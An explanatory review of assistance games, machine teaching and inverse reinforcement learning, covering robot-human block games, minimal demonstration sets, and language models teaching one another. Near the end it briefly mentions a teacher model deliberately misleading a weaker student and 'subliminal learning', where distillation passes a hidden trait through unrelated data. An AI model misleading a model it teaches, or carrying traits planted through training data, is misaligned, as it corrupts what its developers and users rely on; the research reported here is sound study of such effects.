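Their example is a game with toy blocks. The person and robot have already stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the person first. The person wants either a "wide" shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point, and each misplaced block loses one.

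Suppose the person puts a block at the side. That is the only good first move for the wide shape, but it is one of two equally good first moves for the tall shape. A flawless H0 would therefore make it every time when building the wide shape and half the time when building the tall one. If b is the robot's prior probability for wide, Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

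This is the most R1 can infer from the move, because the calculation already assumes that the person makes no mistakes. In general, if the true goal has k best moves and the only alternative goal has m, including all of those k, the limit for any one of the k is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.4 / 1.2, or one third. R1 still assigns the tall shape twice the probability of the wide one, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, R1 would have assigned the tall shape a probability of 1 and completed it by putting its block at the side. So a person who wants the wide shape can't get it, and the same is true for any b below one third, because the ceiling is then below one half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, because nothing the person does can correct it in time.

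### How one round of teaching removes the ceiling

H2 chooses between the two moves by predicting R1's reply. If R1 never made mistakes, someone who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer either move, since R1 would complete that shape in both cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have H2 imagine a literal robot that sometimes slips. If b is 0.2 and that robot follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, it replies on top with probability 0.66 after a side move, and at the side with probability 0.88 after a top move. The person's two moves then have these expected scores:

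| Person's first move | Wants wide | Wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The side move is now best for the wide shape and the top move for the tall one. If R3 assumes that the person always picks the better move, it becomes certain of the goal after one block, whatever its prior.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round reaches the best possible outcome of the whole game under two conditions. First, H2 must have at least one best move for every goal, and no move may be best for two goals. Second, after the signal, the pair must still be able to score as much as if the robot had known the goal all along. R3 then learns the goal immediately, and the pair gets the score of a fully informed team, which no strategy can exceed. Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of actions available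 to the person and the number available to the robot.

The stationery game fails the second condition, because the person with θ = 0.49 must give up 0.02 to send the right signal. The first condition also requires at least as many distinct moves as there are goals. In some cases, one move is best for several goals and the robot needs more than one step to tell those goals apart. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave these cases for future work.

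They checked the block game by calculation, without participants, over a range of priors. As the assumed precision of the person rises, R1's belief levels off at the ceiling and R3's approaches certainty. But R3 is only this confident when the assumed precision is high. With b = 0.2 and the slipping robot above, their formulas make R3 95% sure of the wide shape after a side move if it assumes β = 10 for the person, 53% if β = 3, and 31% if β = 1.

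The signal also weakens as the imagined literal robot becomes more reliable. Top beats side by 0.44 points for the tall shape when that robot's β is 1, but by only about 0.0025 when β is 10. A perfectly rational H2 would act on even that difference, but a person stacking blocks probably would not.

### Accuracy or control

In response to Milli and Dragan's worry about people who don't teach, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point to the control that a pragmatic robot gives its user. They add that such a robot avoids the overconfidence of a literal robot that keeps pursuing the wrong goal.

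They don't calculate what happens when R3 meets a literal person, but their scoring makes it easy to do. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't trying to signal will put the first block at the side half the time. R3 then adds another block at the side and completes the wrong shape. With b = 0.2 and robots that make no slips, the average scores are:

| Robot | Person | Wants wide | Wants tall | Average |
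|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

Milli and Dragan's theorem requires this order. The pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people teach. It does worse with literal people as the prior for the wide shape falls. At b = 0.01, it averages 1.01 with them, while the literal robot averages 1.98.

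So the reply doesn't refute the worry about accuracy, because it judges the robot by whether the person could have made it do what they want, rather than by how often it does. The pragmatic robot does clearly better by that standard, since for each shape there is a first move that leads to it. But that control is of little use to the people Milli and Dragan were worried about, who don't know how the robot will interpret their moves.

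Control still matters because the robot's prior may be wrong. Suppose it gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, but people want that shape half the time. With people who never teach, the literal robot now averages 1 point and the pragmatic robot 1.5. The literal robot is more vulnerable to a wrong assumption about what people want, and the pragmatic robot to a wrong assumption about how they signal. Which error is worse depends on whether users get enough practice to learn the signals and how well the designer knows them.

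*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to tune language-model assistants without inferring a reward. The method maximises a person's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want. In a study, the 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, although it made 38% fewer suggestions. People evidently like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but the study doesn't test whether they can steer a robot whose conventions they don't know.

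### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Kitchens with six recipes are much simpler than real assistance. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in Minecraft, the block-building video game. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions and there are ten block types, counting air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 actions. Each block correctly placed or removed scores 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

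PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to search through possible plans. In tests on unfamiliar houses with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

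To make the problem manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the model of the person and trained the assistant as a best response to it. The simulated person doesn't plan lessons around the assistant's beliefs, so this is no longer a search for a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The quality of the assistant depends on the fixed model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared several with recordings of five people:

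| Model of the person | Error in predicting actions | House built alone in 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 82% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 9% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 26% |
| Real people | – | 25% |

The first two models, which assume people pursue their reward more or less efficiently, predicted poorly and produced the worst assistants. Most theory in this field relies on one or the other. The combination of imitation and planning worked best overall and needed only 18 recorded sessions.

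Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an assistant trained with the combined model on 16 new people, who each built a house alone and with three different partners. They rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when building alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others itself, although no one had programmed it to interpret a broken block as a correction.

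Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way, treating chat messages as actions and hiding the user's full task from the assistant. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a similar set-up where the assistant's reward rises with how well it does the task and falls with the number of turns and the length of the messages. An assistant in such a game has a reason to ask a clarifying question when the answer is worth the user's time.

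### Learning a shared code, with guarantees

AssistanceZero has no proof that its assistant is near the best possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for a simpler game that the two players repeat over many rounds. In each round the person has a new preference and takes one action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start without a shared code and have to develop one as they play.

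With four preferences, and four actions each for the person and the assistant, even this game has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 pairs of policies. But once the assistant's response to each action is fixed, the person can pick whichever action leads to the best result, so a search only has to cover the assistant's responses. Adding a response to the assistant's repertoire helps less the more responses it already has, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with this property.

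Using these, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee that the players' average reward will approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Reducing the average shortfall below that 63% level to a tenth of its size takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of strategy.

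The assistant can use almost any good learning algorithm that adapts to change, and only needs to know its own actions, what the person did and the reward it received. The person's job is harder, because they must run an algorithm that plans for both players, follow their half of the plan and change strategy rarely enough for the assistant to adapt. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover people who choose their actions in the ordinary way. It also doesn't cover long tasks in which one preference lasts for many steps, such as building a house in Minecraft.

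## The smallest set of demonstrations, and learners it was not built for

In machine teaching, the teacher knows both the answer and how the learner reasons, so it can compute the fewest examples that leave the learner with only that answer. The two do not need to agree on a code beforehand. These lessons can be very short, but they depend on details of the learner that the teacher may get wrong.

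### The teaching dimension

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1991) uses the teaching dimension to measure how hard a family of concepts is to teach. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that is enough to single out any concept in the family.

Suppose a glue fails above a certain temperature, and a learner has to find the last safe mark on a dial with 1,000 marks. If the learner sees results at random marks, its error after n examples is about 1/n of the dial (Zhu, 2012, *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*). A learner that chooses its own tests can halve the remaining range each time and finish in ten tests. A teacher who knows the answer needs two examples, the last safe mark and the first unsafe one. With a million marks, the teacher would still need two, while a learner choosing its own tests would need 20.

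The two examples logically exclude every other threshold, so the learner doesn't have to guess what the teacher intends. But the learner must already know that the rule is a threshold and must apply that rule without error.

Rules that combine several features take more examples. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, had people teach a humanoid robot called Simon what counts as a "house". Each example was a pair of paper shapes, one above the other, with six features: the colour, shape and size of each piece. A house is a pink triangle above a square, and the other three features don't matter. If r of a concept's n features matter, the teaching dimension is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1, which is five here. The best lesson goes like this:

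| Example | What it shows | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A house | Each of its six features may or may not matter | 64 |
| A house with the three irrelevant features changed | Those three don't matter | 8 |
| Not a house: the top isn't pink | The top's colour matters | 4 |
| Not a house: the top isn't a triangle | The top's shape matters | 2 |
| Not a house: the bottom isn't a square | The bottom's shape matters | 1 |

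### How untrained people teach

Of 24 people who taught Simon without advice, only six got it to rule out every rule but the correct one. Those six used 10.7 examples on average, about twice as many as necessary. Another eight got Simon to classify every pair correctly, though it hadn't ruled out every wrong rule. Nearly everyone sensibly began with a house, but only two changed all three irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as possible.

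In Shafto and colleagues' experiments, people chose examples much as the theory predicted. But they were marking the corners of a visible rectangle, which is easier than keeping track of which of 64 rules a robot has already discarded.

Cakmak and Thomaz then tested whether instructions help. Twenty more people taught a simulated Simon two concepts, and eight of them taught the first one exactly. Before the second concept, the researchers told ten people to use as few examples as possible, and two of them taught it exactly. They explained the best strategy step by step to the other ten. Three of these taught the concept exactly, but only one did so in five examples.

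The explanation did speed up the early part of the lesson. Over the first five examples, people who had heard it left an average of 18.4 rules still possible, compared with 26.2 for people only asked to be brief and 15.8 for a perfect teacher. Most of them followed the advice about positive examples. Their negative examples often failed because people changed the same feature again, such as by replacing one wrong colour with another. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest letting people show varied positive examples while the robot asks about the rest.

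### Demonstrations that rule out rewards

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) extended optimal teaching from classification to tasks in which one action leads to the next. They also ran a user study in which instructions based on their algorithm helped people choose demonstrations.

An IRL learner that trusts the demonstrator can apply Ng and Russell's condition to each choice it sees: the action a taken in state s must be at least as good as any alternative b. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this becomes

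w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here w contains the feature weights, and μ(s, a) gives the feature expectations for taking action a in state s and then following the usual policy. The inequality limits w to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Each demonstrated choice therefore rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps those whose weights satisfy every inequality.

Because demonstrations can't identify a single reward, Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to teach the set of all reward weights under which the teacher's policy is optimal, which they call its behavioural equivalence class. A learner that infers any weights in this class will perform as well as the teacher, unless those weights give every state the same reward.

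Their example is a grid with two rows and three columns. The task ends in the top-left square. The square beside it is grey, the rest are white, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let w₀ be the reward for a white square and w₁ the reward for a grey one. From the top-right square, the teacher goes down and around the grey square in four steps instead of through it in two. So

w₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≥ w₀ + 0.9w₁ + 0.81w₀

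which simplifies to 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The teacher also heads for the exit instead of lingering on white squares, so w₀ can't be positive. These two inequalities define the whole class. If a white square costs 1 point, a grey one must cost at least 2.54.

A demonstration from the middle of the bottom row is much less informative. The teacher goes left and then up, but going up through the grey square and then left would also take two steps, so the learner finds out only that grey costs at least as much as white. It might settle on a cost of 2 and then wrongly cut through the grey square from the top right. A single demonstration that starts in the top right is enough to teach the learner everything it needs.

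### Choosing the fewest demonstrations

Finding the smallest teaching set is an example of the set-cover problem, in which one has to cover a list of items using as few of the available sets as possible. Here the items are the half-spaces that define the class, and each demonstration covers some of them. Brown and Niekum's algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy and its expected feature totals.
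2. List the half-spaces for every state and every alternative action.
3. Remove any half-space that the others already imply. In the grid, w₀ ≥ w₁ follows from the two inequalities above.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from each possible starting state.
5. Repeatedly pick the demonstration that covers the most uncovered half-spaces, until none remain.

Cakmak and Lopes had instead picked whichever demonstration most reduced the volume of the remaining weights, which they estimated by sampling random points. Brown and Niekum found that this method can stop far too early. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two inequalities together leave only a flat slice of the space. The slice has no volume, so the algorithm stops, even though the slice may contain many different rewards.

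They compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features. Each demonstration was a single choice in a single square, and the averages were:

| Method | Choices shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Set cover without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Random choices from the policy | 17.7 | 10.1% | None |
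| Volume method, 10 million points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |

Removing redundant half-spaces cut the number of demonstrations by about three quarters. The chosen set led to mistakes in fewer than one action in a hundred, compared with one in ten for a random set of almost the same size.

The greedy choice in step 5 doesn't always find the smallest set. Brown and Niekum give its guarantee as a factor of 1 − 1/e, but that factor applies to how much a fixed number of greedy choices will cover. When the set must cover everything, the standard guarantee limits its size to the smallest possible size times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows that finding the smallest teaching set is as hard as set cover even for a learner that only copies a policy, and proves a logarithmic guarantee for the greedy method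 with that learner.

A minimal set can also transfer badly, because it teaches only what the learner needs in one environment. In the grid, it leaves open whether the penalty for a grey square is 3 points or 100. If a new wall made the way round two steps longer, going round would be worthwhile only if the penalty for a grey square were at least 3.79 times that for a white one. A learner that had settled on 3 would cut through, whatever the teacher's true reward was.

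Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes it has a good teacher. For each possible reward, it compares the demonstrations with the set their teaching algorithm would have chosen, and it favours rewards that make the demonstrations look informative as well as optimal. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, it learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But the demonstrations came from the same teaching algorithm, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was correct by design. Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot also did well with simulated teachers that matched its assumption, but it lost its advantage with human teachers.

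### A learner without the teacher's features

The set-cover teacher assumes that the learner perceives every feature the reward depends on. But a human driver teaching a car may care about things that the car's sensors don't register. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) drops this assumption and finds that an optimal demonstration may no longer be the best one for teaching.

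Their example is a corridor of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner can tell only whether it is in the central cell. The optimal policy is to go straight to the right and alternate between the last two cells, which averages 0.75 points per step. But this learner cannot distinguish that from going straight to the left and alternating between the first two cells, which averages −0.75. A teacher who instead alternates between the central cell and the one to its right averages only 0.25. The learner's only other reading of that demonstration averages −0.25, so the worst outcome is better than if the teacher had demonstrated the optimal policy.

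Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity called the teaching risk. Let A be the matrix that turns the teacher's features into what the learner observes, and scale the true weights w* to have length 1. Then

ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Each v changes the features in a way the learner can't detect, so ρ is the largest change in the true reward, per unit of change in the features, that the learner can miss. It is 0 if the learner perceives everything that affects the reward. In the corridor it is 1, the maximum, because the only cell the learner recognises has no reward.

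Scaling the commuter's weights on minutes and turns gives about −0.62 and −0.78. A learner that can't count turns has a teaching risk of 0.78, and one that can't measure time has a risk of 0.62.

Suppose the learner matches the teacher to within ε on the features it observes. Haug and colleagues prove that the difference between their true rewards is less than

ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) × D

D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a change that the learner can detect, so it corrects for the scale of the learner's view. More demonstrations from the same policy can shrink the first term, but neither they nor more careful imitation can change the second.

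The teacher can reduce the second term only by changing what the learner perceives, for example by installing a sensor in a car or telling a person that something matters. Haug and colleagues' algorithm adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most, demonstrates the task, and repeats. In 100 random grids, this worked much better than adding features at random. It did nearly as well as a method that simulated the learner's progress with every candidate feature, but that method is far slower and requires knowing the learner's algorithm.

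The bound is pessimistic, since many simulated learners did well despite a high risk, especially when distant rewards were barely discounted. The method also assumes that the teacher knows exactly which features the learner is missing.

### One lesson for a mixed class

Learners that perceive the same features may still differ in what they can do. In *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Melo and Lopes (2021) drop the assumption that the teacher has a single, known learner and ask when one set of demonstrations can teach a whole class.

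One of their examples amounts to two robots at a fork. One branch leads to a prize worth 1 point per step, and the other takes one step longer but leads to a prize worth 2 points per step. The nimble robot always manages the longer branch, while the clumsy one slips half the time and has to try again. With a discount factor of 0.6, the small prize is worth 1.5 to both robots from the fork. The large prize is worth 1.8 to the nimble robot but only 1.29 to the clumsy one, so a demonstration of either branch misleads one of them.

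In some classification tasks, learners with very different starting beliefs can all learn from the same examples, if there are enough of them. Those examples show the concept directly, but a demonstration reveals a reward only through what that reward would make a particular learner do, so more demonstrations at the fork don't help.

Melo and Lopes conclude that if two learners have different best policies for the same reward, no single set of demonstrations will in general teach both. They argue that demonstrating an action where the learners' best actions differ misleads one of them, while leaving that demonstration out lets both treat the two actions as equally good.

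The second half of that argument is too strong. In another of their examples, the same action at a fork takes two learners to opposite places. A demonstration somewhere else shows which place is better, and each learner then finds its own way there. If the reward they infer is the one the teacher had in mind, one demonstration has taught both, although their best policies differ. The conclusion is better read as a warning that a teacher can't count on the same lesson working for different learners.

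Even learners that share a best policy can draw different policies from the same demonstrations. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, proved that for any set of demonstrations that omits some state, one can construct two learners that draw different policies from it. The later paper shows that differences in the discount factor or in the features used to represent the reward can have the same effect.

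Teaching each learner separately solves the problem, but it takes more effort as the class grows. Melo and Lopes' SplitTeach algorithm computes a teaching set for each learner, shows everyone the demonstrations that all the sets share, and gives each learner the rest separately. If 20 learners have ten demonstrations in common, the teacher shows each of those once instead of 20 times, which saves 190 demonstrations. In simulations, SplitTeach always taught the task perfectly and never took more effort than separate lessons.

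JointTeach, the other algorithm, finds the single set of demonstrations that minimises the total squared loss across the class. It takes the least effort, but some learners may end up with the wrong policy. Both algorithms require an accurate model of every learner, which is hard for the teacher of a large class to obtain.

### A learner with preferences of its own

So far every learner has tried to do what the teacher did. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) considers learners that also have preferences of their own, such as a vegetarian watching a robot cook a roast chicken. The learner tries to match the teacher's feature totals but resists anything that violates its preferences.

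In their grids, a star is worth 1 point, a plus 0.9 and a dot 0.2. The best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. One learner dislikes green markers, which lie on or next to the stars. It won't follow a teacher that collects stars, and it learns nothing useful about the pluses because the teacher never visits them.

If the teacher knows about the preference, it can demonstrate the best policy that the learner would accept. Tschiatschek and colleagues tested this with a learner that gave its preferences twice as much weight as matching the teacher. Averaged over ten random grids, the learner that avoided green markers earned 0.01 points after ordinary demonstrations and 7.20 after demonstrations chosen for it. A learner without preferences earned about 8 after either kind. For the learner with the most dislikes, the chosen demonstrations raised the reward from zero to only 1.30,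 because little of value was left that it would accept.

A teacher who doesn't know the preferences can discover them from the learner's responses. In one method, the teacher keeps a set of the feature totals that the learner might accept, removes part of it whenever the learner fails to match a demonstration, and then demonstrates the best policy that remains. In the other, the teacher starts from what the learner did last and demonstrates something slightly better. Both require the teacher to observe the learner's behaviour accurately after each round. For the learner that avoids green markers, now with firm limits on what it will accept, the results on grids of ten squares by ten were:

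| Teacher | Learner's reward |
|---|---|
| Knows the preferences | 7.62 |
| Ignores them | 3.94 |
| Assumes every dislike in the study | 1.68 |
| Narrows the acceptable set, third round | 7.50 |
| Narrows the acceptable set, final round | 6.85 |
| Improves on the last response, third round | 6.14 |
| Improves on the last response, final round | 7.64 |

The cautious teacher, who assumed that the learner had every dislike, did much worse than the one who assumed it had none, so a wrong model of the learner can be worse than no model. The method that narrows the acceptable set did best early on, but its performance then declined, which Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute to approximations in computing the learner's response.

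### A teacher who cannot see what the learner knows

A set-cover teacher prepares the whole lesson in advance. A driving instructor watches the pupil and picks the next exercise accordingly. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a learner that adjusts its reward weights after every demonstration:

new weights = old weights + η × (features of the demonstration − features the learner expected)

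This is the adjustment from the taxi model, made one route at a time, and η sets the size of each step. A teacher who knows the learner's weights and update rule can always choose the demonstration that moves the weights closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations this teacher needs to bring the learner's reward within ε of the teacher's own grows only with log(1/ε). Cutting the error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about as many demonstrations as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. The proof assumes that demonstrations can push the weights in nearly the right direction and that the learner can represent a good enough reward.

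Real teachers can't read a learner's weights. Kamalaruban and colleagues' "black-box" teacher also works without them, and without the learner's update rule. It periodically tests the learner to estimate its behaviour from each starting point, then gives a demonstration from the one where the learner's expected reward differs most from the teacher's.

They tested this in a driving simulator with eight types of road, five of each. The learner could already avoid cars and stones, but had not learned about grass, pedestrians or lanes reserved for cars with several occupants. The black-box teacher concentrated on roads that required the missing skills. The learner improved far faster than with random demonstrations, and nearly as fast as with the teacher who could see everything. On roads with reserved lanes, the black-box teacher outperformed that teacher because it directly targeted the largest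 loss of reward.

Testing made up for most of the knowledge the teacher lacked, but it required many tests. After every five demonstrations, the teacher ran five test drives from each of the 40 starting points, an average of 40 per demonstration. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) studies the harder problem of teaching with few tests.

The black-box teacher failed when the learner couldn't represent the goal. In a second experiment, driving in a reserved lane was worth 1 point but brought a 5-point penalty if police were present. The learner's reward was a weighted sum of features, which couldn't express this combination, so no demonstration could fix its mistakes on these roads. The teacher's tests correctly located the mistakes but didn't measure whether they could be fixed. Because the performance gap on these roads remained the largest,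 the teacher kept demonstrating them, and across all the roads the learner ended up worse off than with random demonstrations. When Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a reward function that included a squared term, the same teacher again did much better than random.

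## Language models as the learners

The learners in the previous section might lack a feature or have preferences that conflict with part of a lesson, but each applied its own rules without error, as classical machine teaching requires. That assumption is reasonable for a program such as a decision tree, but much less so for a language model that picks up a rule from a few examples in its prompt.

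### Teaching a learner that makes mistakes

Telle and colleagues replace the perfect check with an error function:

γ(c, x) = P[ĉ(x) ≠ c(x)]

Here c(x) is the correct answer to whether example x belongs to concept c, and ĉ(x) is the learner's answer, which may change from one attempt to the next. The chance of error depends on both the concept and the example. For instance, a learner is more likely to make a mistake when checking whether 8,250,715,087,503 is prime than whether it is even.

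A teacher who knows these errors will choose different examples. Suppose the target is "numbers ending in 7" and the teacher wants to rule out "prime numbers". In theory 27 does this, because it ends in 7 and isn't prime, but a learner that mistakes 27 for a prime one time in ten will keep the wrong concept that often. If the same learner misjudges 13 only one time in a hundred, the teacher should instead say that 13 is not in the target set.

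Since such a learner can always slip, the teacher can't be certain of conveying the exact target. Telle and colleagues therefore borrow a standard from learning theory, "probably approximately correct". A teaching set S is good enough if

P[sim(L(S), c*) ≥ q] ≥ p

L(S) is the concept the learner picks, c* is the target, and sim is the share of examples on which the two agree. With q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the learner must have at least a 90% chance of picking a concept that agrees with the target on at least 95% of examples. If the learner must also apply the concept, sim has to account for the mistakes it makes when applying it.

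Finding the best teaching set is slow, because the teacher may have to compare every set up to the permitted size. With 1,000 numbers to choose from, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. Telle and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in running time.

The learner's method matters too. A naive learner discards a concept as soon as one example seems to contradict it. A prudent learner counts how many examples each concept seems to fit and picks the highest count. Telle and colleagues illustrate the difference with two concepts that disagree about two examples. The learner makes an error 10% of the time on the first example and 20% on the second, whichever concept it is checking. If a lesson succeeds only when the target comes out alone on top, the chances of success are:

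| Examples shown | Naive learner | Prudent learner |
|---|---|---|
| Second only | 64% | 64% |
| First only | 81% | 81% |
| Both | 71% | 89% |

The extra example helps the prudent learner but gives the naive one another chance to discard the correct concept. After ten examples with a 5% chance of error on each, a naive learner will have discarded it 40% of the time.

More examples can hurt the prudent learner in Telle and colleagues' model, although they also state a theorem that this cannot happen when errors depend only on the example and stay below one half. If the second example had an error of 40% instead of 20%, showing both examples would reduce the prudent learner's chance of success from 81% to about 75%. The prudent learner gives every check the same weight, so an unreliable check can cancel a reliable one. It would do better to weight each check by its reliability.

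### Divisibility lessons for GPT-5-nano

To see whether such errors affect a real model, Telle and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning effort set to minimal. The five concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the examples were the numbers from 1 to 1,000. For each example and each of the five divisors, they first asked the model 20 times whether the example was divisible by that divisor. They used the share of wrong answers as their estimate of the error function.

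They then took each number that only one of the five divides, and asked the model 100 times which one that was. When the model had made few errors in checking a number, the teaching error for that number was often zero and always below 10%. A teacher who ignored the checking errors could easily pick a number with a teaching error above 50%, and sometimes one with an error of 100%.

Some numbers worked well as teaching examples even though the model made many errors when checking their divisors. GPT-5-nano got 79% of the yes-or-no questions about 305 wrong, but always picked 5 as the divisor. Only one of the five numbers it was asked about divides 305, so a model that answered "yes" every time would get 80% wrong, and the errors may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes". Telle and colleagues suggest instead that the model confirms the right divisor without testing the others. Their example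 is 735, but both 5 and 7 divide it.

Teaching was much harder when the model had to combine two examples, such as finding the number that divides 35 but not 119. Checking errors still predicted teaching errors, but less strongly. Telle and colleagues used two quick heuristics to pick a pair of examples for each concept. The resulting teaching error rates ranged from 39% to 100%, compared with 80% for guessing among the five numbers.

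With single examples, the same heuristics led to errors of at most 2%, but two of their ten choices could not have taught the target. They picked 305 for the multiples of 11 and 132 for the multiples of 13, and neither number belongs to the set it was meant to teach. The low error in those two cases means only that the model correctly named some other divisor.

The experiment also leaves out much of what makes learning from examples difficult. The prompt lists the five possible concepts and asks directly about divisors, so the model has to do arithmetic but doesn't have to work out what kind of rule the examples illustrate. Telle and colleagues chose GPT-5-nano because stronger models made almost no errors on this task. A teacher of a stronger model would need to allow for such errors only with concepts that are hard for it to check.

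### When the teacher is also a language model

A language model can also learn from explanations, including those written by another language model. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), Saha, Hase and Bansal found that a stronger model's explanations improved a weaker model's answers, even on later questions that came without an explanation. But a teacher that deliberately misled the student could reduce the student's performance to chance.

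Later work has compared ways of teaching. Patania, Annese and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Naturally*, had one copy of GPT-4o teach another an invented taxonomy of ten alien species. Each species had five features, such as its diet and habitat, which made 50 facts that the learner could not have known already. After a dialogue of 40 turns, the learner tried to write out the whole taxonomy. Patania and colleagues tried ten strategies on one taxonomy, then tested two of the best and two of the worst on three taxonomies. The average number of facts recovered was:

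| Strategy | First test | Three taxonomies |
|---|---|---|
| Explain from general categories down to examples | 49.4 | 46.5 |
| Explain, pausing for the learner's questions | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Only answer the learner's questions | 22.6 | 25.2 |
| Start from examples and let the learner infer the categories | 0.2 | 20.9 |

The 0.2 result for teaching from examples is weak evidence against the strategy, because the first test had only one dialogue per strategy. In the second test, the results for teaching from examples varied so widely that some lessons must have conveyed nearly everything and others almost nothing.

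The strategies differed partly in how much the teacher said. The number of facts mentioned in the dialogue correlated at 0.89 with the number the learner recovered, so top-down explanation may have worked better simply because the teacher stated all the facts.

Remembering the facts didn't predict how well the learner used them. Patania and colleagues had each learner identify one of eight species by asking yes-or-no questions. The number of facts a learner could write out had no detectable relationship with the number of questions it needed (r = −0.04).

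*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured teaching by how much a student's exam results improved. The student, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. Each teacher saw the topics a question involved but never the question itself, so it couldn't give away the answer. The student answered 60.5% of the maths questions correctly without help. A list of the topics alone raised this by 4.4 points, and the teachers' lessons raised it by 6.0 to 7.6.

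Li and colleagues then gave three of the teachers worked example problems to use in their lessons. In all three cases the student improved less than it had from the list of topics alone:

| Teacher | Gain without example problems | Gain with example problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Claude 4 Opus | 7.1 points | 2.7 points |

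Li and colleagues read the dialogues and concluded that the examples had distracted the teachers. The teachers gave the student problems to solve and corrected its particular mistakes instead of explaining each topic. This is plausible, but the study covers one way of using examples, in one subject, with one student, so it doesn't show that examples are bad for language models in general.

Lessons without examples could also do harm. In chemistry, physics, biology and geography, the student did worse after lessons from each of the three teachers tested than with no lesson. GPT-5's chemistry lessons lowered the student's score by 5.7 points. The bare list of topics also lowered its scores in these four subjects. A teacher that assumes relevant information can only help would not predict these drops.

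### Traits that spread through unrelated data

In all these studies the lesson was text in the learner's prompt. Developers can also teach a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen data to change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They often use another model's output as the data, which is called distillation. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found that distillation can pass on a trait even when the data contain no reference to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

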